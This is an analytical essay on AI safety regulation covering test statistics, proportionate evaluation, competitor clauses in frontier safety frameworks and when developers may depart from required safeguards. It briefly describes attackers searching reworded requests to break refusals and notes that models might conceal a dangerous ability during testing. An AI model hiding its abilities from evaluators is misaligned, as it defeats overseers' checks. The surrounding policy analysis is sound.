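The 3/n rule for drug trials also applies to tests of AI models. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

Whether a developer can afford this depends on what it is testing. If an automated test conversation costs one cent, three million of them cost $30,000. If each attempt at a long hacking task costs $100, three million attempts cost $300 million. Evaluators therefore run the most realistic tests very few times. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 of its attempts at the simulated attack on a corporate network, which rules out only success rates above about 18 per cent. If its true rate were 10 per cent, someone who used it to try the attack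 twenty times would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating the whole test until a model passes can also undermine the result. A model that fails exactly once per million trials has a 5 per cent chance of completing three million without a failure. If its developer could repeat the test with new trials after each failed test and report only the pass, the model would have an even chance of passing within 14 tests. A law that relies on test results should require developers to report every test.

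The trials must also be independent. Transluce ran about 650 conversations with each model variant, but used only 157 simulated users. For a variant with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.5 per cent if every conversation were independent, but about 2 per cent if conversations with the same simulated user always turned out the same way. In the second case, running more conversations with the same users would make the test look more thorough without lowering the bound.

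### Attackers and changing use

The 3/n rule describes accidents better than attacks, because ordinary users come across bad replies at random while attackers search for them. If a model's failure rate is one in a million, an attacker whose software tries three million random variations of a request has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. A developer needs the same number of trials to certify the model at that failure rate. The attacker can then reuse and publish the successful request, and everyone who copies it may succeed every time.

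Attackers can usually do better than random guessing, because they can use each partial success to decide what to try next. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the wording or formatting of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Testers who use only one wording will miss many of these failures.

A model's failure rate is an average over everything people do with it, so the rate can change when use changes, even if the model and its attackers don't. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 tasks when it acts as an agent, and never in ordinary conversation. If agents account for 1 per cent of use, the overall rate is one in a million. If their share rises to half, the rate becomes one in 20,000, fifty times as high. The earlier tests would still be accurate, but only for the old mix of uses. Developers therefore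 need to report a separate failure rate for each main use, and to monitor how each use's share changes after release.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl want to bring aviation-style certification to AI. A public authority would set in advance the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on its system's failure rate lies below δ.

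Their method could reduce the amount of testing needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. It makes many small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian, and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the evaluator can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The method then averages these results over many inputs and adds a safety margin.

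The paper's main example is an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The paper doesn't work out how many images this would require, but it can't be done with the formula it chooses for the margin, Hoeffding's inequality. With n images, and a probability α that the bound is wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For the bound to lie below δ, n must be at least ln(1/α)/(2δ²). At the paper's confidence level of 99 per cent (α = 0.01), this means at least 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if one failure per billion images were acceptable. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. A test that simply counted failures and allowed none would need about 4.6 billion images.

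The method suits language models even less well, because their scores often don't follow a normal distribution. In one check on typing errors, it estimated that a model would withstand 94.44 per cent of them, close to the true figure of 94.61 per cent. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it lapses if the system or its use changes materially. It could be useful for narrow tasks with a limit like one in a hundred, but it can't yet show that a general-purpose model is safe from misuse.

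### How much testing is proportionate

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, so the AI Office can't simply demand every test that might reveal something. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work out what this means for evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They propose three conditions:

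- The evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk.
- It must be necessary, meaning that no equally informative evaluation is less burdensome.
- Its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

They apply these conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval takes few resources to run and points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help probably couldn't manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to take the most resources. All three can be necessary, because each provides some level of information using fewer resources than the others.

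A regulator could begin with a cheap test and require a more demanding one only if the result was worrying or unclear. Suppose the cheap test costs $10,000 and clears 80 of 100 models, and the demanding one costs $1 million. Testing the models this way would cost $21 million, compared with $100 million for giving them all the demanding test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) similarly often requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

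The savings depend on dangerous models rarely passing the cheap test. A model may fail to show a dangerous ability because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too little time, and it may do much better once criminals have spent months working with it. Some models might also conceal an ability. Regulators should therefore give the demanding test to a random sample of the models that passed the cheap one. If five of the 80 turned out to be dangerous, the cheap test would need replacing.

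Mougan and colleagues would also take account of the provider's size, which is more lenient towards small firms than British workplace law is. But a small company's lack of money doesn't make its model less dangerous. The government would do better to pay for part of the test than to accept a weaker one. They sensibly add that it matters how far a developer caused its own constraints. A developer that leaves two days for testing before a launch has little reason to complain about a lack of time.

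They describe how much information is enough as an open research problem. The value-of-information calculation offers one answer, that a test's burden is too great if it exceeds the losses the test is expected to avoid. This works tolerably for cyber-attacks, where modellers can at least try to estimate the numbers. For biological weapons, a regulator would have to guess both q and L.

### Objections to mandatory evaluations

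The tests are immature. Levy and Perl quote a warning that approval based on benchmarks could "falsely certify unsafe systems", and a developer with a certificate might take less care than one without. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as a licence or a defence in court, but a weaker one against requiring developers to run tests and publish the results, because outsiders can then see how poor the tests are. The EU's wording contains a tension, since the newest methods are seldom standardised. A regulator that insists on standard protocols may get results that are comparable but come from outdated tests.

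Cost is a less serious objection for the largest models. A $1 million evaluation would add less than 1 per cent to a $140 million training bill, but about 7 per cent for a model at the EU's lower threshold. Delay can be far more expensive. If a model would bring its users $6 billion of benefits a year, a month's delay would cost them $500 million, many times the $35 million that a perfect test was worth in the earlier example. It is therefore fair to call evaluations cheap only if developers can run them during training or the danger is large enough to justify waiting.

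Critics also fear that mandates will entrench the largest companies, which already have safety teams and lawyers. New York's legislature notes that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so its law requires little new of them. The revenue test addresses much of this objection by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from publishing a framework. But it creates a safety gap, because a well-funded start-up could train a model as capable as any and release it for anyone to copy, while having to give the public little more than a short description of it. A better exemption would depend on what the model can do, which a cheap screening test could determine.

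A broader objection is that mandates on developers distract from better defences. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may progress rapidly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience could include repairing vulnerable software faster or detecting epidemics earlier.

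Resilience measures can reduce harm even from models that the law can't reach. Suppose regulated models account for 60 per cent of the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks, and foreign or freely copied models account for the rest. A safeguard that halves the harm from regulated models prevents 30 per cent of the total. A resilience measure that reduces the harm from every model by 30 per cent initially prevents the same amount. If the regulated share later falls to 20 per cent, the safeguard prevents only 10 per cent of the total, while the resilience measure still prevents 30 per cent.

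This is a strong case for spending more on resilience but a weak one for abandoning evaluations, because defenders need to know what to prepare for. Freely available models tend to trail the best ones by some months, so testing the best models gives software companies and hospitals advance notice of what criminals will soon be able to do. Resilience can also be slow to build, and no amount of it would fully offset a severe engineered epidemic. It has no obvious funder, since a company that repairs widely used software protects many others for free. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its oversight office, and legislators could use a similar levy to pay for defences.

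## When a developer may depart from a required safeguard

The argument for legal duties allows a developer to depart from a required safeguard or evaluation, but some departures are much easier to justify than others.

Suppose a law requires every chatbot to display a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. A developer that instead connects the user to a human counsellor inside the chat has replaced the safeguard. A developer that gets an exemption because its chatbot is sold only for checking computer code has omitted the safeguard under an exception. A developer that ignores the rule because it thinks crisis lines don't work has disregarded its duty on its own judgement. Older safety laws often allow replacements and exceptions, usually if the company asks first, but they rarely let a company decide for itself whether to follow a rule.

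### Replacing a safeguard

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer can apply to OSHA for a permanent variance, which lets it use its own method instead of the one a safety standard requires. The employer has to prove that its workers will be as safe as they would be under the standard. It must also tell them about the application, and they can ask for a hearing. OSHA can change or revoke the variance.

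Aviation has a similar rule. The FAA can certify an aircraft that does not meet a design requirement if other features provide "an equivalent level of safety". Small aircraft normally had to show in flight tests that they could recover from a spin. The Cirrus SR20, which the FAA certified in 1998, relied instead on a wing that resists spinning and a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. If the FAA had insisted on the usual test, pilots might not have had the parachute, which also helps after a mid-air collision or an engine failure.

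Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that doesn't follow the Code of Practice for the most capable models can instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the European Commission. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, would have to do this for any model with systemic risk. The Code also encourages signatories to find more efficient methods that are at least as safe.

Proving that a substitute is as safe as the prescribed safeguard is difficult, and the better the prescribed safeguard is, the harder it becomes. Suppose a prescribed filter lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If a developer tests its own filter on 300 such requests and none gets through, it can be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the prescribed filter lets through only one request in 100,000, the developer would need to test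 300,000 requests with none getting through. The tests also have to resemble what attackers will try once they know about the new filter.

An alternative safeguard can leave the total harm unchanged but change who suffers it. A regulator could reasonably refuse an alternative that prevented one more death among adults but one fewer among teenagers than the required safeguard.

### Omitting a safeguard under an exception

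Some duties require only what is reasonably practicable, so a company can omit a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk and still comply. This exception doesn't always cover every requirement in a law. In the Australian Government's September draft of the Digital Duty of Care Act, it applies to the general duty to keep people safe but not to the yearly risk assessment, so a company can't skip the assessment because it is expensive.

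Only an exemption from the minister can remove that requirement. Under the draft, the minister may exempt a service or class of services that poses "little risk to users of the service in Australia" or has few users there. The minister must seek and consider the online safety regulator's advice before granting an exemption, and may attach conditions to it.

The draft lets the minister exempt a product that either has few users or poses low risk to them, so a dangerous product with few users could qualify. A service with 5,000 users and a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of death would be expected to kill five people a year, half the number in the running example among 100 million. The low-risk ground also ignores risk to people other than users, so it could cover a tool for writing convincing fraudulent emails. The minister could refuse an exemption in both cases, but a better rule would require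 low risk to everyone affected.

Other exceptions give a company more time. OSHA can grant a temporary variance to an employer that can't meet a new standard by its starting date because the necessary staff or equipment aren't available. The employer must have a plan for complying and protect its workers as well as it can in the meantime. Being unable to afford the safeguard is not a valid reason. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar rule. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic couldn't apply immediately, the company would reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready. OSHA decides whether an employer's interim measures are good enough, but Anthropic would have decided this for itself.

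The EU's Code also has an exception for shortages. Signatories normally have to let independent evaluators test their models, but they may skip this testing if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible if qualified evaluators are scarce. But a search could also fail because the company offered too little time or money, so the Commission should check the reason.

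### What a court will excuse

A developer that breaks a safety law without permission may still have a defence if someone sues it. Many American courts treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, unless the defendant has an excuse. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, lists several excuses. A defendant may be excused if it made reasonable efforts to comply, if it did not know the facts that made the statute apply, if the rule was confusing, or if complying would have been more dangerous than not complying.

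The New York case *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) is the standard example of the last excuse. A brother and sister were walking along a highway with the traffic behind them, although a statute required pedestrians to walk facing it. They had chosen that side because the other had far more cars. A car hit them from behind and killed the brother. The state's highest court held that breaking the rule didn't make them negligent, since obeying it would have exposed them to greater danger.

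A developer could use this excuse if, for instance, a required filter malfunctioned and began blocking advice on how to treat a poisoning, but not merely because it disagreed with the law. The pedestrians in *Tedla* faced an unusual situation in which following a generally sound rule would have defeated the rule's purpose. A developer that expects the same problem every day has time to ask the regulator for a variance. An excuse that succeeds in a civil suit also may not protect the developer from a regulator's fine.

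Following common practice is a weaker defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the weather reports in time for them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

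AI developers therefore can't justify leaving out a safeguard by pointing out that their competitors leave it out too. But the ruling concerned radios, which were cheap, reliable and already on sale. A court would have less reason to blame a developer for leaving out an experimental safeguard that nobody had shown to work.

### Clauses about competitors

Some companies' safety frameworks nevertheless allow them to do less because of how competitors behave. Such a clause weakens any promise to halt a release when dangerous capabilities appear before the right safeguards are ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies had set conditions for halting a release in that situation.

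OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles its most dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to meet four conditions:

- It confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
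- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to Astra, the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

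OpenAI's conditions, like those for a workplace variance, require equivalent safety and public notice. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it gives no number for a "meaningful" increase. Being more protective than a competitor is also a weak condition. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attempted misuse and the competitor's stopped 90 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 91 per cent and still be more protective, even though nine times as many attempts would succeed on its own model.

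Anthropic used to have a similar clause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Later versions let the company reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Ayobami (2025) objected in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that such decisions should "never be left to the discretion of competing labs".

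Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, reverses this arrangement. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but promises to try to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Anthropic previously had to justify doing less because of a competitor, but now it doesn't have to do everything it recommends until its competitors do the same. The new promises may be easier to keep, but outsiders will also see fewer departures they can question.

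Anthropic justifies such departures by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could lose its ability to do safety research. Google says in its framework, as quoted by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, that its use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", because some safeguards are much less valuable if only one company applies them.

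A competitor clause in a voluntary policy can't override a statute. But California and New York mainly require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose legally binding framework contained such a clause could weaken its safeguards without breaking the law. In California, the developer could also change its framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's policy, both companies address these laws in separate documents, so the legal effect of a competitor clause depends on whether those documents include one.

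### How marginal risks add up

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Several other companies use the same idea when deciding whether a model is dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asks whether a model makes possible a "net new" outcome, and Microsoft compares the model with tools already available, including models anyone can download. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also compare models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, and their own previous models. The choice of comparison can change whether a model looks dangerous.

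Transport regulators in Europe use a similar-sounding principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", which says that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new railway replaces an old one, because the total risk doesn't rise. But a new AI model usually joins the models that people already use, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than any of them.

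Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent a year, and everyone agrees that more than 2 per cent would be unacceptable. Each developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the existing risk by no more than a tenth. After n releases that each use the full allowance, the yearly risk is

1% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Yearly risk | Increase from the latest release |
|---|---|---|
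| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| 16 | 4.6% | 0.4 points |
| 24 | 9.8% | 0.9 points |

The risk passes the agreed limit with the eighth release and reaches almost five times that limit with the twenty-fourth, even though no developer has broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

The problem would disappear if every developer measured the total against the original 1 per cent and stopped at 2 per cent. But the first seven releases would use up nearly all the allowance, and the next developer would have to wait even though its model was no worse. Alternatively, the allowance could be divided equally, so that each of twenty developers could add 0.05 percentage points. Someone would have to allocate the shares and enforce them, which companies can't easily do by voluntary agreement.

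A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it could hold a careful developer back while less careful ones go ahead, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies still use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as quoted by METR, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the AI models of 2023. A company can therefore judge how dangerous its model is against a fixed baseline and still decide on its safeguards by looking at its competitors.

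Judging each developer by the marginal risk it adds can also leave no one responsible. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if neither releases its model but 3 per cent if one or both do. If both release, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the risk, although together they have tripled it.

A marginal risk estimate correctly predicts what happens if one of two companies changes its behaviour and the other doesn't. It is a poor basis for a rule that applies to both, because a legislator can change both companies' behaviour at once. A developer should therefore publish its estimate of the total risk along with the marginal one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi interprets Anthropic's new Risk Reports as meant to do this, including when a model adds little to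 a total that is already high.

### Five cases

A law might require a company that sells a coding assistant to engineering firms to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal planning, because 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show them. If the company argued that its users were different, it could test this by checking a random sample of 100,000 of them. If it found no cases, the rate would be below about 0.003 per cent, a fiftieth of ChatGPT's, provided that its detector worked and that users behaved similarly from week to week. The company would then have good grounds for an exemption, as long as it checked again when it acquired new kinds of customers.

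If a developer can be exempted from a safeguard because its users are at lower risk than the population studied, it should also have to accept stricter duties when its users are at higher risk. An app for people recovering from an eating disorder, for example, probably has more vulnerable users than that population, so its developer can't use the population average to justify ordinary safeguards.

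Suppose a law requires chatbots to end any conversation about suicide and show a crisis line. This rule could do more harm than good when applied to a chatbot built to support people in crisis. Its developer wants the chatbot to keep talking to the user while a trained counsellor joins the chat.

A developer whose chatbot keeps talking to users when the rules require it to cut them off will have trouble proving that this saves lives. Suppose that 12 in 10,000 users die within a year if the chatbot cuts them off, and 8 in 10,000 if it doesn't. A trial would need about 98,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But if continuing the conversation raised the share of users who accept human help from 20 to 30 per cent, a trial with about 300 people in each group could detect the increase. A regulator could reasonably accept that increase as evidence,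 while requiring the developer to investigate every death and report how many users it lost contact with.

This would replace the required safeguard, and a regulator should allow it only for services that have counsellors available. A general chatbot that kept people talking with no one to take over would have a much weaker case for replacing the safeguard.

Some safeguards require intrusive monitoring. Suppose a law requires a developer to scan every conversation on its servers for signs that a user is in danger. The developer proposes instead to run a smaller detector on each user's phone, which would show a crisis line without sending anything to the company. If the server's detector recognises 90 per cent of people in danger and the phone's recognises 80 per cent, the phone's would miss 100 more of every 1,000 people in danger.

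The comparison changes if monitoring makes people less open. If 200 of the 1,000 people in danger would not confide in a chatbot that they knew was scanning them, the server would detect only 90 per cent of the other 800, or 720 people. The phone would detect 800. The developer therefore needs evidence about how users respond to monitoring as well as how accurate its detector is.

Without that evidence, the developer is asking the regulator to accept less safety in return for more privacy. The Australian draft allows privacy as a reason for omitting a safeguard, and in some cases that reason should be enough. But the developer shouldn't present the change as an equally safe replacement.

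**A competitor without the safeguard.** In the running example, a safeguard reduces the expected deaths among 100 million users from ten a year to five. Suppose it also annoys some users, who switch to a competitor that has no such safeguard. If the competitor's product is as dangerous as the developer's own would be without the safeguard, dropping the safeguard can't save lives. Even if every user switched, the expected deaths would be ten a year, the same as if the developer had dropped it.

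The argument for dropping it is better if the competitor's product is more dangerous. Suppose it would kill forty people a year among 100 million users, and a share x of the developer's users would leave because of the safeguard. The expected number of deaths among all these users would be

5(1 − x) + 40x.

This is more than ten if x is above one in seven. A developer making this argument should therefore have to show how many people would leave, how dangerous the alternative is, and that a less annoying version of the safeguard wouldn't keep those people.

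Deliberate attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for the weakest system. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with no protection, a filter on one company's model may do little to stop them. That strengthens the case for relaxing an expensive filter, but only for abilities that the competitor's model also has. Some criminals will still use whatever model they already know, and the filter works against them.

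In either situation, the better solution is to make the competitor add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic's earlier clause committed it to advocate for regulation if it ever lowered its own safeguards. If a regulator has authority over both companies, one company's lack of safeguards is a reason to enforce the law against that company, not to excuse the other. The argument for excusing a developer is stronger when its competitor is in a country outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

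A developer that thinks the official risk estimate is wrong may be right, since official estimates are often poor and the developer usually has better data about its own product. But it also has a financial interest in a low estimate. Boeing knew the 737 MAX far better than the regulator did, and still misjudged how pilots would react.

Letting each company act on its own estimate also makes it more likely that one will drop a worthwhile safeguard by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one is likely to take it even if most think it harmful. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile, and each of ten developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one drops the safeguard is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per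 cent. A mistake with a chatbot would mainly affect that developer's users, but one mistaken release of a model that anyone can copy could expose everyone.

The developer should normally comply while it challenges the estimate, in court if necessary, where the benzene producers succeeded. A regulator can make such challenges easier by publishing its calculations and promising to revise them when a company supplies better data. The developer also has to act if it learns that the official estimate is too low. American courts treat a safety statute as a minimum, so a company that complied with one may still have been negligent.

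### Conditions for a justified departure

These cases suggest five conditions that a developer should normally meet before it replaces or omits a safeguard:

1. It has evidence that the risk will be equal or lower, including for vulnerable groups and for people who don't use the product.
2. It has written down its reasons beforehand, along with the results that would change its mind.
3. It has notified the regulator.
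4. Someone outside the company has reviewed the evidence.
5. It can restore the safeguard quickly if it turns out to be wrong.

The requirement of equal or lower risk is stricter than the gross-disproportion test, which lets a company accept more risk to avoid an excessive cost. If a legislature has adopted that test or an exception for privacy, a developer that meets its terms may lawfully omit a safeguard even if the risk rises, but should still have to state how much extra risk it expects. The requirement of equal or lower risk applies when the developer claims that its own method is just as safe, or when no exception covers what it wants to do.

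Writing reasons down beforehand matters because people are good at finding justifications later. Anthropic (2026) describes several times it fell short of its own policy in the policy's first year. It finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The three-day delay probably did no harm, and publishing the lapses was better than hiding them, but the company that missed the deadline also decided whether missing it mattered and then relaxed the rule.

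Outside review addresses this conflict of interest. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. Reviewers must be able to see the data, ask what the estimate leaves out, and reject a developer's argument without losing their next contract. They don't have to know more about the product than the developer does.

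A developer needs stronger evidence to depart from a safeguard if it can't undo the departure. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can quickly restore a filter, but one that has published its model's weights can't. A regulator might reasonably allow the first company a month's trial on evidence that would be far too weak for the second.

### When the conditions are too strict

These conditions should include an exception for emergencies, because people could die if a safeguard suddenly began giving dangerous advice and the developer had to wait for outside review. American aviation rules allow a pilot to break them as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the pilot must send the regulator a written report afterwards if it asks for one. A developer could likewise switch off a faulty safeguard at once, notify the regulator within 72 hours, and get a review soon afterwards.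 The exception should end when the emergency does, and it shouldn't cover a commercial deadline or a competitor's launch.

Delay can do harm even without an emergency. Suppose a good departure saves five lives a year, a bad one causes ten deaths a year, and a review takes three months but catches every bad one. If one proposal in four is bad, allowing four proposals immediately would save a net five lives in the first year (three times five, minus ten). Reviewing them first would save about eleven, because the three good ones would each run for nine months. If only one proposal in ten is bad, allowing ten immediately would save a net 35 lives and reviewing them first about 34. Review is therefore clearly worthwhile when developers often make bad proposals, but it may not be when bad proposals are rare. A regulator could speed up approval for developers whose earlier proposals had turned out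 well.

A developer may have to try a new method to get the evidence it needs for permission to use it. American workplace law has a third kind of variance for this problem, which lets an employer join an approved experiment with new ways of protecting workers. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer try a new safeguard on a random 5 per cent of users, with an agreed stopping point. Users should know about the trial.

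For small companies, the main objection is cost. The Office of Impact Analysis reports a concern that small or low-risk services may feel they have to comply with Australia's duty of care even though they don't think the present law covers them. Requiring each of them to commission an outside review before omitting a safeguard would make this worse. The Australian draft partly addresses the problem by letting the minister exempt a whole class of services at once. Fifty developers of similar coding assistants could then rely on one review instead of paying for fifty.

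A small company with a dangerous product may be unable to enter the market if it can't afford either the required safeguard or the evidence for an alternative. That is a loss if the product would have helped people. A regulator could reduce the loss by paying for the review or letting the company start with a limited number of users. A one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death would mean one expected death a year among 10,000 users, compared with 10,000 among 100 million. But users don't agree to a higher risk just because the company has less money, so the limit on users should stay until the evidence improves.
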